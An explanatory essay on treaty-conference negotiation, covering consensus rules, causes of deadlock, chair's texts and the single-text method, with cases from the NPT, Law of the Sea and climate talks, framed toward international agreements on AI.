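# Chair's texts and proximity talks in negotiating international AI agreements

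## How treaty conferences decide and why they deadlock

At a treaty conference, governments negotiate the text of an international agreement or review how an existing one is working. One delegate presides as chair or president. Many conferences adopt a text only if no government formally objects, and talks under that rule often stall. The presiding officer can then try writing a compromise draft (a chair's text), carrying offers between parties who will not settle face to face (proximity talks), or redrafting the disputed words in the last hours. Whether any of these can work depends on how the conference makes decisions and why it has stalled.

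The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2026, the last day of a four-week conference in New York to review the treaty, a paragraph on Iran was still in square brackets, which negotiators put around text they have not agreed on. The Arms Control Association quotes the sentence in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026): "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." This was a weakened version of the first draft, which had also mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026). Unnamed diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, and that Iran refused it. Iran also wanted to restore a passage from an earlier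 draft that condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page document forward for adoption. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, because he could see that there wasn't one. The treaty, which has 191 parties according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), therefore went without an agreed review for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Viet, however, called the sentence on Iran a very important reason and said that other sections were in difficulty too.

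### Who does what

The plenary, the meeting at which every delegation has a seat, makes the formal decisions. *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Mace, Mrema and colleagues, 2021), a handbook for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), describes the chair, bureau and secretariat that support it. The chair runs the meeting and must be impartial, so a delegate may not argue for her own country while acting as chair. The bureau, usually with members from each regional bloc, oversees the session. The secretariat handles documents and arrangements, and sometimes drafts text when the parties ask.

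A plenary of well over a hundred delegations is too big to draft in, so it sends the hard questions to smaller groups. A contact group takes up one disputed issue. It is open to all parties but usually consists of those the chair has invited because their views differ. The chair may also gather a few prominent negotiators as "friends of the chair". The handbook also lists a "non-group", which a chair can call when delegations are so reluctant to negotiate that they need somewhere to talk without the pressure of a negotiation.

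States mostly work in blocs. The UN has five regional groups (Africa, Asia, Central and Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others), which serve mainly to fill seats on bureaus. Groups based on shared interests do more of the bargaining, and a small island state may belong to several at once. Touval (1989) points out in *Multilateral Negotiation* that more than 150 states could negotiate the law of the sea because they had sorted themselves into far fewer groups.

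The scope of a treaty conference depends on its mandate, the decision by a parent body that starts the talks and sets out what they should produce. In a 2022 resolution, the UN Environment Assembly gave negotiators a mandate to write a treaty on plastic pollution that deals with the whole life cycle of plastic. Bryce (2026), in *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*, reads the mandate as support for limits on production, while a group of petrochemical producers pushed for better waste management instead. When a mandate is vague or contested, the original disagreement continues in the talks.

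Delegates also have instructions from their own governments. IISD's *What Makes a Successful Environmental Negotiation Possible?* describes these as directions to advance domestic interests. Instructions are separate from credentials, the document issued by a head of state or government or a foreign minister that proves a delegate's authority to represent the state (UNEP, 2023, draft handbook). A delegate whose credentials are in order can still lack permission to make any concessions.

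### From proposal to treaty

A text usually starts as a proposal from one delegation or coalition. A facilitator then takes delegates through it line by line in an informal meeting, and does so again as amendments come in, according to the United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation*. A delegate who dislikes a phrase asks for brackets around it. Delegates who keep quiet count as having accepted the phrase, so they have a reason to ask for brackets before they have decided whether they object. Mace and colleagues give an example sentence on national reports in which "are urged to", "shall", "must", "should" and "may" all stand in brackets. "Shall" would create a duty and "may" would not, so most of the negotiation is about which verb to use. If delegates cannot agree on the wording, the chair may step in, sometimes with a chair's text.

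Adoption fixes the words of a treaty but does not yet bind anyone. States sign it, and then each one decides at home whether to ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Environmental treaties normally require ratification by 20 to 30 percent of the potential parties, according to Mace and colleagues. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was stricter, requiring 55 ratifications, including developed countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of the developed world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The final document of a review conference like the one in New York does not go through these later stages, because it is a political statement about an existing treaty.

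### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Under consensus, a conference adopts a text without a vote when no state formally objects. Unanimity is stricter because every state must positively agree. Touval notes that under consensus, states' support for a text may vary a good deal, and a state that dislikes the text can let it pass and put its reservations on record. The United States went further at the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina. It refused to join the final declaration and merely "took note" of the agreements, yet the conference could still end in agreement.

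Christiana Figueres, an architect of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, has complained that governments now treat consensus as if it meant unanimity, Bryce reports. Any state willing to bear the embarrassment of objecting can then veto a decision. Consensus has still spread, even to bodies that could vote. Touval cites a count in which more than half of UN General Assembly resolutions since 1975 passed without a vote, compared with 23 percent in 1950.

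Many environmental treaties allow a vote if consensus fails, often requiring a two-thirds majority. David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Bryce that the possibility of a vote makes states negotiate in good faith because none of them wants to lose one. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance worries that outvoted states would walk away. Both are advocates giving an opinion, and Bryce, who followed the plastics talks for three years, doubts that a vote could have resolved the disagreement there. The doubters' case seems stronger, because a majority can adopt a treaty over a state's objection but cannot make that state ratify it. A vote therefore achieves least where the objecting state controls what the treaty is meant to limit.

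Many conferences also work on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Delegates settle paragraphs provisionally, and any of them can reopen an early concession if the rest of the deal disappoints. This makes trades possible, because a state can give way on finance without fear that the others will keep the concession and then refuse it what it wants on monitoring. UNEP advises delegates that the outcome on their issue may depend more on the overall balance of the package than on the merits of their case. The rule also means that a single open paragraph can hold up all the settled ones.

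### What each side gets if the talks fail

Every party judges a draft against its no-agreement outcome, meaning what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose country A could halt a weapons programme and, in return, wants to inspect sites in country B. A would lose 12 points from the halt and gain 2 from each yearly inspection. B would gain 30 points from the halt and lose 3 from each yearly inspection. Assume for now that both get zero if they fail to agree.

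| Inspections a year | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | −3 |

If country A will accept six or more inspections and country B will accept ten or fewer, the zone of agreement runs from six to ten. Any deal in that range leaves both countries at least as well off as no deal would. They will still disagree about the number, since A prefers ten and B prefers six.

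Now suppose B discovers it could build a defence against A's weapon, worth 15 points to B, and would do so only if the talks failed. B's no-agreement outcome has risen from 0 to 15, so it will accept at most five inspections. A still needs at least six, so the zone has vanished, even though the draft has not changed and neither side is acting out of spite.

Adding issues to the package can restore the zone of agreement. If A offers a trade concession that gains B 9 points and loses A only 1, B can accept up to eight inspections and A needs at least seven. Touval regards such differences in what parties value as the main basis for package deals. Large conferences have more of these differences, but they also have more vetoes. Under consensus, the zone is the overlap of every party's range, so a third country that insisted on eleven inspections would eliminate it again.

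### Five causes of deadlock

Talks are deadlocked when no proposal on the table can be adopted and no party with a veto is changing its position. Deadlocks have at least five causes, though they look similar from outside. A chair can do something about only some of these causes.

The hardest cause of deadlock to overcome is that the parties' interests do not overlap. After the sixth round of the plastics talks failed in Geneva in August 2025, Colombia said that a small number of states did not want an agreement. If that was right, those states preferred no agreement to any treaty the majority would have accepted, and better drafting could not have helped. A chair can suggest new issues to trade, but the parties have to make the concessions. If they don't, the deadlock will last until someone makes failure worse for the states holding out, or circumstances do.

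Hidden information can also cause deadlock when a deal does exist. In the original example, A might claim to need nine inspections and B might claim that it can accept no more than seven. They appear to be two inspections apart, but both are bluffing to get a better deal, and both would accept any number from six to ten. Neither wants to be the first to admit this. A chair is better placed to solve this problem than the other causes of deadlock, at least in principle. She can ask each side privately what it would accept, then propose eight without revealing either answer. This works only if the parties are more candid with her than with each other, which they may not be.

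Sometimes a party has little objection to the text under discussion but blocks it to get something else. Romania, Malta and Turkey did this in 1975 at the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a 35-state negotiation across the Cold War divide. According to Touval, they delayed the end of the conference by withholding consent to the Final Act until the other states accepted their separate proposals. Malta held out even under threat of exclusion. A chair can partly address this problem by finding a smaller concession for the holdout or moving the linked issue to another forum, but other delegations then learn that holding out works.

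Delegates may also lack instructions. A new compromise can be something their capital did not foresee, and since silence counts as acceptance, the safe response is to object. Coalitions make this worse, because a bloc that took weeks to agree on a position cannot easily change it overnight. Touval quotes a description of the developing countries in commodity trade talks as prisoners of their own bargaining structure, for whom losing unity would have been the greatest harm. The chair cannot write delegates' instructions herself, so her main remedy is to allow time, by circulating the draft early enough for ministries to read it and pausing the meeting while delegates phone home.

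Finally, conferences get stuck on procedure. When the plastics negotiators met in Paris in 2023 to start on a text, Saudi Arabia, supported by Iran, India, Brazil and China, refused to go on until the rule that allowed a two-thirds vote was in brackets. The argument took up two of the five days. Delegates then in effect bracketed the rule, noted that the question was still open, and never returned to it. A chair can often set such a dispute aside so that work can start, or ask the parties to proceed under provisional rules. But the Paris dispute was about who could block the treaty, and setting it aside left every state with a veto in practice for the rest of the talks.

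These causes are hard to tell apart while a conference is running, because a state with a genuine red line behaves much like one that is bluffing. The Iran sentence in New York looks like a case of no overlap, since one government wanted the words in and the other wanted them out. But each government may instead have been waiting for the other to give in. Viet said he chose not to force the question so that he could stay neutral, so nobody found out whether either would have objected aloud.

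### Agreements about AI

The same problems arise for three kinds of international agreement on artificial intelligence. Weapons rules would prohibit or restrict systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The main forum for these rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to continue talks for two more years (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A general convention would set common duties for governments across many uses of AI and could leave the details to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. Limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would restrict how developers train, test or release those systems,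 and would have little effect unless the few states where the developers work took part.

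## The chair's text: kinds, drafting and the single-text method

A chair's text is a draft that the presiding officer writes on her own responsibility, either as a basis for talks or as a final compromise. Delegates use the phrase for documents that differ in who owns the wording and in what a state must do to change it.

### Who owns the words

A compilation text lists all the states' proposals side by side without choosing between them. Any state can add a sentence by submitting it, and no other state can remove it, so these documents tend to grow. In the spring of 2012, governments preparing for a UN summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro had a draft of more than 200 pages. In two weeks they provisionally agreed on 21 of its 420 paragraphs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 May* (2012). The co-chairs then wrote an 80-page version. After another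 week of talks, delegates had agreed on 70 paragraphs, though 259 still contained brackets.

A rolling text is a draft that the chair revises and reissues after each round to reflect the discussion. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons worked from one. The chair controls the wording, so a state that wants a change has to convince her that other delegations would support or at least tolerate it.

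In the single-text method, one drafter or team does all the writing, and everyone else only criticizes the draft. The *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* describes the drafter asking the parties to note how and why the current version is unacceptable. A state that wants a change explains what is wrong and leaves the drafter to fix it. When the drafter can't improve the text any further, the parties accept or reject it as a whole.

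A final text is one that the chair has stopped revising. States can no longer change it, but they can let it pass, object to it or, if the rules allow a vote, try to defeat it.

| Kind of text | Who owns the words | How a state changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation text | Each state owns its own proposals | It submits new wording |
| Rolling text | The chair | It convinces her that others would support the change |
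| Single negotiating text | A third party who does all the drafting | It explains what is wrong and waits for the next draft |
| Final text | The chair | It can't; it accepts or objects |

Documents often mix these kinds, and a conference may discuss two kinds at once. In 2015, while governments were negotiating the Paris climate agreement, the co-chairs produced shorter and clearer versions of a long text that the parties had compiled in Geneva. Third World Network (2015), an advocacy group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries, reported that the co-chairs called their own versions "non-papers" with no status. The Geneva text would remain the only official document until the parties withdrew it in Paris. This arrangement makes a chair's draft safer to discuss, because a state that dislikes it can return to its own wording in the official text, but it also gives the chair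 less control over the talks.

### The Law of the Sea texts

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea met from 1973 to 1982 to write a single treaty on all uses of the ocean. Its second president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, lists the obstacles in his lecture outline *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*. The conference had 164 participating states and 25 agenda items, he writes, and it started without one preparatory document.

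Three main committees divided up the work. The second, which handled coastal waters and the high seas, began with something close to a compilation, a paper called "Main trends" produced at Caracas in 1974, which set out the formulas that best represented each school of thought. Lake writes in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* that after six weeks of deadlock at the next session, in Geneva in 1975, delegations turned to "the expedient" of having the three committee chairs draft a text. Lake thought the session had done little to improve the chances of a treaty, though the delegates did go home with a draft.

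The conference requested the text on 18 April, and the first part of the draft is dated 7 May. In a note attached to the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), the conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, described it as an informal "procedural device" that gave the conference something to negotiate from. It did not prejudice any delegation's position or represent an accepted compromise, and states kept the right to submit amendments or new proposals. These disclaimers mattered because no government had agreed to the contents. They allowed a delegate to discuss article 9, for example, without conceding that it should be included.

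The big change from "Main trends" was that the new text contained no alternatives. Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela, who chaired the second committee from 1976, notes this in his account of its work and adds that the text had very few blanks (Aguilar (1976), in *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee*).

Aguilar's committee then went through the draft article by article, in 53 informal meetings over less than eight weeks. The United Nations' *Statement on the work of the Second Committee* (1982) describes the procedure. Delegations could comment and suggest wording, but they were not to submit formal amendments. They also agreed to a "rule of silence", under which a delegation broadly content with an article would say nothing about it, and silence on a proposed change would count as lack of support.

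Delegations did not have to defend the chair's wording to keep it, but several had to speak in support of any change. This reversed the usual incentive to ask for brackets. Aguilar revised the text on that basis in 1976.

In 1977 the president, Amerasinghe, and the committee chairs merged the separate parts into one composite text. Amerasinghe explained the procedure in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977). He could make suggestions on any article, but each chair had the last word on his own committee's subjects. Where there had been no negotiation, they kept the old wording, apart from consequential changes. Each chair therefore answered for his own part, though Amerasinghe denied that this was "a new doctrine of collective irresponsibility".

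He also distinguished the composite text from the draft that the 1958 conference on the same subject had used. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, wrote that earlier draft. It had the status of a "basic proposal", which meant its wording would stand unless the required majority voted it down. The 1977 text had no such formal protection.

The British government called the seabed part of the text unacceptable. That part came from Paul Engo of Cameroon, the chair of the first committee, and it contained provisions that the conference had never discussed, according to the UK Parliament's *Law of the Sea Conference*. One of the government's objections was to limiting seabed mining to 60 percent of each year's growth in demand for nickel.

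The following April, the conference adopted a rule that no single person, whether the president or a committee chair, could introduce changes to the text on his own initiative. Changes had to emerge from the negotiations or be presented to the plenary and win enough support there. An earlier version of the rule, in the United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978), required a change to be acceptable to "an overwhelming majority". The adopted version required "widespread and substantial support", which leaves more to judgement. Both versions also required a change to offer a substantially improved prospect of consensus. The president and the committee chairs became jointly responsible for revisions, so Engo could no longer have the last word on his own part of the text.

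The rule may have been a reaction to texts like Engo's, since it would have stopped a chair from adding undiscussed provisions without first testing them in plenary. It also favoured the existing wording, because a state that wanted a change had to show widespread support, and states that opposed the change only had to prevent this. In practice, this gave the text some of the protection that Amerasinghe said it lacked.

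Even before the rule, what a chair put in a draft could be hard to remove. In 1975 the first committee's chair wrote that the new International Seabed Authority would have its seat in Jamaica, because the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had taken that position in Caracas. Malta and Fiji later offered to host it too. Amerasinghe acknowledged in his memorandum for the United Nations that the conference had still not discussed the question by July 1977, but Jamaica stayed in the text with a note about the other two offers. The Authority is now in Kingston, though the Group of 77 might have won the argument for Jamaica even if the chair's draft had not made it the default.

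The revisions took far longer than planned. The 1978 timetable set aside the week of 8 May for rewriting the composite text, but the first revision did not appear until 1979. Two more followed in 1980, and in August 1981 the leadership reissued the draft as the conference's official text.

The conference did not vote on any matter of substance until its last day, 30 April 1982. Koh (1983), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, found it ironic that the United States asked for the vote after always insisting on consensus. The result was 130 in favour, 4 against, including the United States, and 17 abstentions. The treaty still limited production from the seabed, which Koh, citing American experts among others, described as more an ideological problem for the United States than a practical one. Seven years of revising a single text had produced a treaty that most of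 the world could accept, but had not removed that objection.

### How a chair drafts one

A chair starts by asking each delegation privately what it could accept. Koh ran a negotiating group at the Law of the Sea conference in three stages: a full meeting of about 140 delegations, then about 30 experts, then four people. Three of the four came from developing countries (Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan) and the fourth from the United States. Aguilar chose members for his small groups to balance opposing interests and regions. He also wanted some delegations whose own positions might help them find a compromise.

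Next the chair chooses a structure. The 1977 text dropped the old division by committee and worked outwards from the coast, from the waters a state controls to the international seabed. It also included a preamble and final clauses, which the conference had not yet discussed, in wording that Amerasinghe hoped would provoke nobody. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in 1994 that the chair of a later UN conference, on fish stocks that cross the limits of national waters, had rearranged his draft to put the contentious issues first. This order makes it harder for delegates to spend a session polishing the parts they already agree on, though they may find the disagreements discouraging.

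The hardest part of drafting is deciding how the rest of the text will make up for an article that hurts a group of states. Some coastal states wanted rights over their continental shelf (the shallow seabed that extends from the shore) beyond 200 miles, and other states wanted those rights to stop there. Aguilar judged that the package needed to recognise the wider claim. The coastal states suggested sharing some of the revenue from the outer shelf in return.

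Engo faced a similar problem with the payments that mining companies would make to the Seabed Authority. A royalty, or fixed charge on production, would give the Authority a predictable income from the start, but companies would have to pay it when they could least afford to. A share of profits would be easier on the companies and might bring in more if mining did very well, but the Authority would need powers to check their accounts. Engo's draft combined the two, along with a mining fee, and left out all the figures because he thought it was too early for them. Delegates could then consider how companies would pay before arguing about how much. However, as the United Nations memorandum acknowledges, nobody can judge such a bargain without the figures, so any agreement on it is only provisional.

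A chair may also decide to withhold a compromise. In the summer of 1976, Aguilar offered no compromise formulas in any of his groups. He had already indicated possible solutions when he introduced the revised text, and he worried that new wording from the chair would leave delegates unsure which draft they were negotiating. He thought it was up to the delegations to find a compromise at that stage.

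The chair then releases the draft, and a poor reception can undo the earlier steps. A draft that only one side likes loses much of its value, however well it is written. In June 2010 the chair of a UN climate working group, Margaret Mukahanana-Sangarwe of Zimbabwe, circulated a revised draft late on the night before the closing plenary. At the plenary, many developing countries criticised it and some rejected it outright, while most developed countries welcomed it or gave it cautious support (Third World Network).

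The co-chairs of the 2015 climate talks first edited the negotiating text lightly, then cut it heavily. Their summer version was 83 pages, only two fewer than its predecessor, because they had clarified the options without removing any, according to IEMA's *New Paris negotiating text published*. In the autumn they cut the draft to nine pages. Developing countries complained that the short version favoured developed countries, and officials had to postpone the schedule in Bonn to allow what Cuff, in *UN expands climate text in bid to placate developing nations*, calls "surgical insertions". The draft grew back to 34 pages by Cuff's count, while IEMA's *Climate talks make progress* gives the figure as 32.

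Figueres, then head of the UN climate secretariat, admitted that the longer text was wordier and less coherent, but thought this was worth accepting to get governments to take ownership of it. Although she had an interest in sounding positive, she was probably right. States can tolerate a chair who clarifies their proposals, but if the chair deletes them, states may insist on restoring them before discussing anything else.

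After releasing the text, the chair revises it, and no formula tells her when to stop. A good sign that it is time is that every change that would please one delegation would lose another. Often she stops because time has run out. Some states will object to problems she could have fixed if she stops too early, but delegates will have time to reopen what they had settled if she goes on too long. If she calls a draft final and then changes it, she will struggle to convince anyone that the next one is final.

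### Camp David and the single-text method

In September 1978 US president Jimmy Carter invited the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David, his country retreat, to negotiate peace. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who studied negotiation at Harvard, describe the talks in *Getting to Yes* (1981). The American team listened to both sides and wrote a draft that committed nobody. They asked for criticism, rewrote the draft, and asked again. After 13 days and about 23 drafts, the Americans had a text they thought they could not improve. Carter recommended it, and both sides accepted. A peace treaty followed in 1979.

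In *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, Simmons credits Fisher with creating the method, but Fisher and Ury thank the international lawyer Louis Sohn for introducing them to the idea. The Law of the Sea chairs were using a version of it three years before Camp David.

Fisher and Ury explain the single-text method with a couple planning a house who each want a different kind. If they each draw a plan and then bargain over it, every change feels like a defeat. An architect could instead ask them both what they need, sketch something, and ask what is wrong with the sketch. Neither has to give anything up to answer. They face only one real decision, at the end, when they can see everything they would get.

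In ordinary bargaining a government makes many decisions, and each is risky because the government may concede something and get nothing back. With 150 governments, making each concession conditional on everyone else's is nearly impossible. For this sort of reason, Touval considers the single text almost essential in multilateral talks but merely useful in talks between two parties.

He also says the method is limited because it assumes that the parties already accept a basic framework for agreement and allows for marginal changes within it. The plastics negotiators didn't agree on whether their treaty should limit production at all. A chair can write a draft for such talks, but many delegates will say it is the wrong kind of treaty, and she can't resolve that objection by adjusting clauses.

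Camp David is weaker evidence for the single-text method than its fame suggests. Carter dealt with two leaders who could make decisions on the spot, and he could offer both of them American support. Touval argues that mediators have more leverage in security disputes between two hostile camps, where the mediator may be the only one who can provide side payments. In large economic negotiations, many other participants can provide them. It is hard to tell how much of the result came from the 23 drafts and how much from what the United States could offer.

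### Why the first draft matters

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, analysed the single-text method in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). He treated each draft as a point on a graph, with one axis for each party showing how much that party would value the deal. The mediator begins with a draft that nobody needs to like, then looks for changes that make every party better off. When she can help one party only by hurting another, no joint gains remain, and she should ask for a decision.

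Suppose three states, X, Y and Z, are negotiating, and the chair issues three drafts. Each state scores the drafts and compares them with its no-agreement outcome.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Opening draft | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Revised draft | 50 | 38 | 44 |
| Last draft | 52 | 47 | 46 |

All three states would reject the opening draft, but the chair has only asked them what is wrong with it. The revised draft is better for everyone, and X and Z would now sign. Y would not, because the draft gives it 38 points, still less than the 40 it gets if the talks fail. A revision can therefore improve a draft for every state and still leave one with a reason to veto it. The last draft beats no agreement by 7 points for X, 7 for Y and 6 for Z, so all three accept.

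Suppose the chair had started from a different draft, perhaps one built around Y's proposals. Her revisions could have led to a text worth 46 to X, 58 to Y and 43 to Z. All three states would accept that text too, but Y would gain 18 points over its no-agreement outcome, while X would gain only 1 and Z only 3.

The chair can't move from either final text to the other through changes that help all three states. In a move to the second text, X would lose 6 points and Z would lose 3, and in a move back, Y would lose 11. The total scores, 145 and 147, don't settle which text is better, because a point for X need not be worth the same as a point for Y. The opening draft can therefore determine who gains most, even if every revision benefits all three states. So states have good reason to fight over the draft, as the developing countries did in Bonn, even though it supposedly commits nobody.

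The example also makes the chair's job look easier than it is, because a real chair can't see the scores. She has to rely on what the states tell her, and they may exaggerate. Suppose Y responds to the last draft by saying that it can't accept anything worth less than 50. If the chair believes this, she might rewrite the text so that it is worth 49 to X, 51 to Y and 44 to Z. All three would still accept, but Y would have gained 4 points by bluffing, at the expense of X and Z.

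A chair who only made changes that helped everyone would refuse Y's demand. The 1978 rule at the Law of the Sea conference gave chairs a similar reason to refuse, since a change that helped one state at the others' expense would not attract widespread support. But if Y's claim is true, refusing leads to deadlock, so the chair has to guess whether it is. If she asks for reasons as well as demands, she has something to check the claim against. A state that is bluffing then has to invent a problem with the draft, which the chair can try to solve.

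### An experiment with citizens

Historical cases cannot show what would have happened with a different method. In the best-known experiment on something like single-text mediation, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to do the drafting. People in small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a public policy question. The model wrote several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked the one with the best predicted ranking across the group. The members then criticised the statement, and the model revised it.

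For comparison, the researchers asked one participant in some groups to act as mediator and write the group's statements. Participants preferred the model's statements to that person's 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. The whole study had more than 5,700 participants. Group members' views often moved closer together during the process. Successful statements followed the majority view but also included dissenting views. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

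This is encouraging about the drafting itself, because it shows that someone who isn't a party to a disagreement can write a text from people's opinions, revise it using their criticisms, and end up with something that more of them endorse. But the preference for the model was modest, and the human drafters it beat were ordinary participants with no experience of mediation. The comparison was also between two kinds of drafter, so it doesn't show that working from a single text is better than bargaining over rival ones.

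Citizens in a study also differ from delegates at a treaty conference. They have no instructions, so they can change their minds without consulting a ministry. They belong to no bloc, have no veto, and won't be punished at home for a concession. Because the statement binds nobody, they have little reason to hide what they would accept.

Delegates can take part in drafting without changing their positions. In 1976, one of Aguilar's small groups held six meetings on the continental shelf and spent much of its time on how states might share the revenue from beyond 200 miles. The group discussed the rate of payment, who would be exempt and who would benefit, and Aguilar thought a concrete agreement was possible that session. At the final meeting, some delegations said they had taken part in a constructive spirit but still held that the shelf should stop at 200 miles.

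## How far a chair can move a conference

A chair who controls the draft can steer states towards one acceptable text rather than another. Researchers disagree about how different the agreement would have been without her.

### What states hand over to a chair

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments give a chair power, even though they guard their authority closely, because talks without a chair tend to go wrong. The agenda fills up with more proposals than anyone can handle. States hide what they would accept and miss a deal that all of them want. When the group has to deal with outsiders, such as another organisation, it can't send everyone. States therefore let the chair manage the agenda, broker deals and represent the group.

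When states vote, a chair can decide the result by managing the agenda. Suppose three states are choosing between drafts A, B and C by majority. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every draft loses to some other draft. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If she starts with B against C, A wins.

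Tallberg thinks a chair's influence comes from private information and control of procedure. Delegations tell the chair in confidence what they would accept, so she knows more about their positions overall than any one of them does. The secretariat also gives her expert advice on the subject and the rules. She decides how often the conference meets, who attends the smaller meetings, whether delegates work from rival proposals or a single text, and how to sum up what they have agreed.

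These powers help the group find a deal, but the chair can also use them for her own ends. In Tallberg's theory, she finds the agreements that leave no joint gains unused, then picks the one closest to what she wants. In the earlier example, states X, Y and Z would all have accepted either of two final texts, but one text gave Y far more. A chair from Y would have reason to steer towards it.

The way states choose a chair affects how much freedom they give her. In the European Union, the Council presidency rotates among member states, and Tallberg expects them to tolerate some self-interest from the chair because each will get a turn. When states elect a chair from among themselves, they can pick someone whose country has moderate or weak views on the subject. They can also limit her term or appoint co-chairs who will watch each other. If they appoint an official of the organisation instead,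 they worry less about favouritism towards one country, although she may have her own ambitions for the organisation.

Most of Tallberg's evidence comes from the EU. In case studies of talks chaired by Germany and France, Tallberg (2009) found that governments holding the presidency made negotiations more efficient and also shifted the gains in their own favour. But Germany and France are two of the EU's most powerful members and would have had a lot of influence without the chair. Tallberg also asks how far the findings apply outside the EU, which is an unusual organisation. Most countries at a UN conference can't expect a turn in the chair, so they have less reason than EU members to tolerate a chair who favours their own side.

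### Four chairs who pushed their own plans

Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2011), in *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations*, looked at UN bodies that worked by consensus or unanimity. They call a chair a policy entrepreneur if she puts effort and reputation into a proposal in the hope of a return, which may be an outcome her country wants or credit for reaching a deal. They studied four cases in which chairs did this, and two of the chairs got what they wanted.

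In January 1992, Britain held the monthly presidency of the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had just dissolved, and Britain wanted Russia to take over its permanent seat quickly, before other countries could ask whether the list of permanent members needed changing. After private talks with the other permanent members, Britain called the Council's first summit of heads of state and government, officially to discuss the Council's role after the Cold War. Leaders do not have to submit credentials to sit on the Council, so nobody could challenge Russia's. In its welcoming speech, Britain committed the Council to accepting Russia as the successor. Countries that wanted wider reform were unhappy but kept their objections quiet.

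The other success was in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired in the 1960s and used to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 they sent the UN General Assembly a report that deliberately exaggerated their progress, which led the Assembly to ask for a draft treaty by 15 March 1968. The co-chairs then presented near-finished drafts with little real negotiation, and made some concessions to the states without nuclear weapons only shortly before the deadline. Those states would have been blamed for the failure if they had refused, and they let the draft through.

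The two chairs who failed were Paul Engo, with his 1977 text on seabed mining, and Razali Ismail of Malaysia, who tried to enlarge the Security Council in 1997. Blavoukos and Bourantonis conclude that political support made the main difference. Britain had the support of the other permanent members, and the superpowers had the support of their allies and the patience of the non-aligned states. Engo sided with the most uncompromising developing countries, and Razali's plan had influential backers but no support from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries.

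The cases offer much less evidence about private information, which is central to Tallberg's theory. Chairs gather it in private, and Blavoukos and Bourantonis could neither confirm nor rule out its effect. Razali had met 165 of the UN's 185 members before he presented his plan, so he probably knew their positions about as well as a chair can, but the plan still failed.

The successful chairs were also great powers, so a sceptic could attribute the two successes to the power of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and see the chair as just a convenient position from which to use it.

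### The case that leaders add little

In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), Andrew Moravcsik makes a version of this argument about the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. He asks why governments with millions of employees and long negotiating experience would need a handful of international officials to give them ideas. He argues that if a compromise is worth having, an interested government can propose it, or a smaller neutral one can mediate.

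He checked this against the five main negotiations that created or amended the Community's treaties between the 1950s and the 1990s. For each, he asked whether officials had started, mediated or built support for something governments would not have managed alone. He found their efforts were generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive". The exception was the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty on completing the common market. Officials helped by bringing together businesses and ministries that had not organised themselves. Even then, they made the agreement more efficient without tilting it towards their own preferences.

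In the 1950s Jean Monnet, whom many people regard as the father of European integration, put his effort into a joint atomic energy agency. He privately urged leaders to drop the common market, which German and Dutch politicians had proposed and which turned out to be the important part. In 1965 Walter Hallstein, the first president of the Community's executive, tried to tie a farm deal to more central financing. France boycotted the Community for six months, and Hallstein lost his job.

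Moravcsik studied officials who had no vote and no formal control over the agenda or text of these treaty negotiations. A conference chair has some of that control, so his findings do not apply directly to chairs. He credits Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, with some of the mediation in the 1950s and treats this as evidence that governments could manage without officials. But Spaak also chaired the committee that prepared the treaty, so the example suggests that a chair can influence a negotiation.

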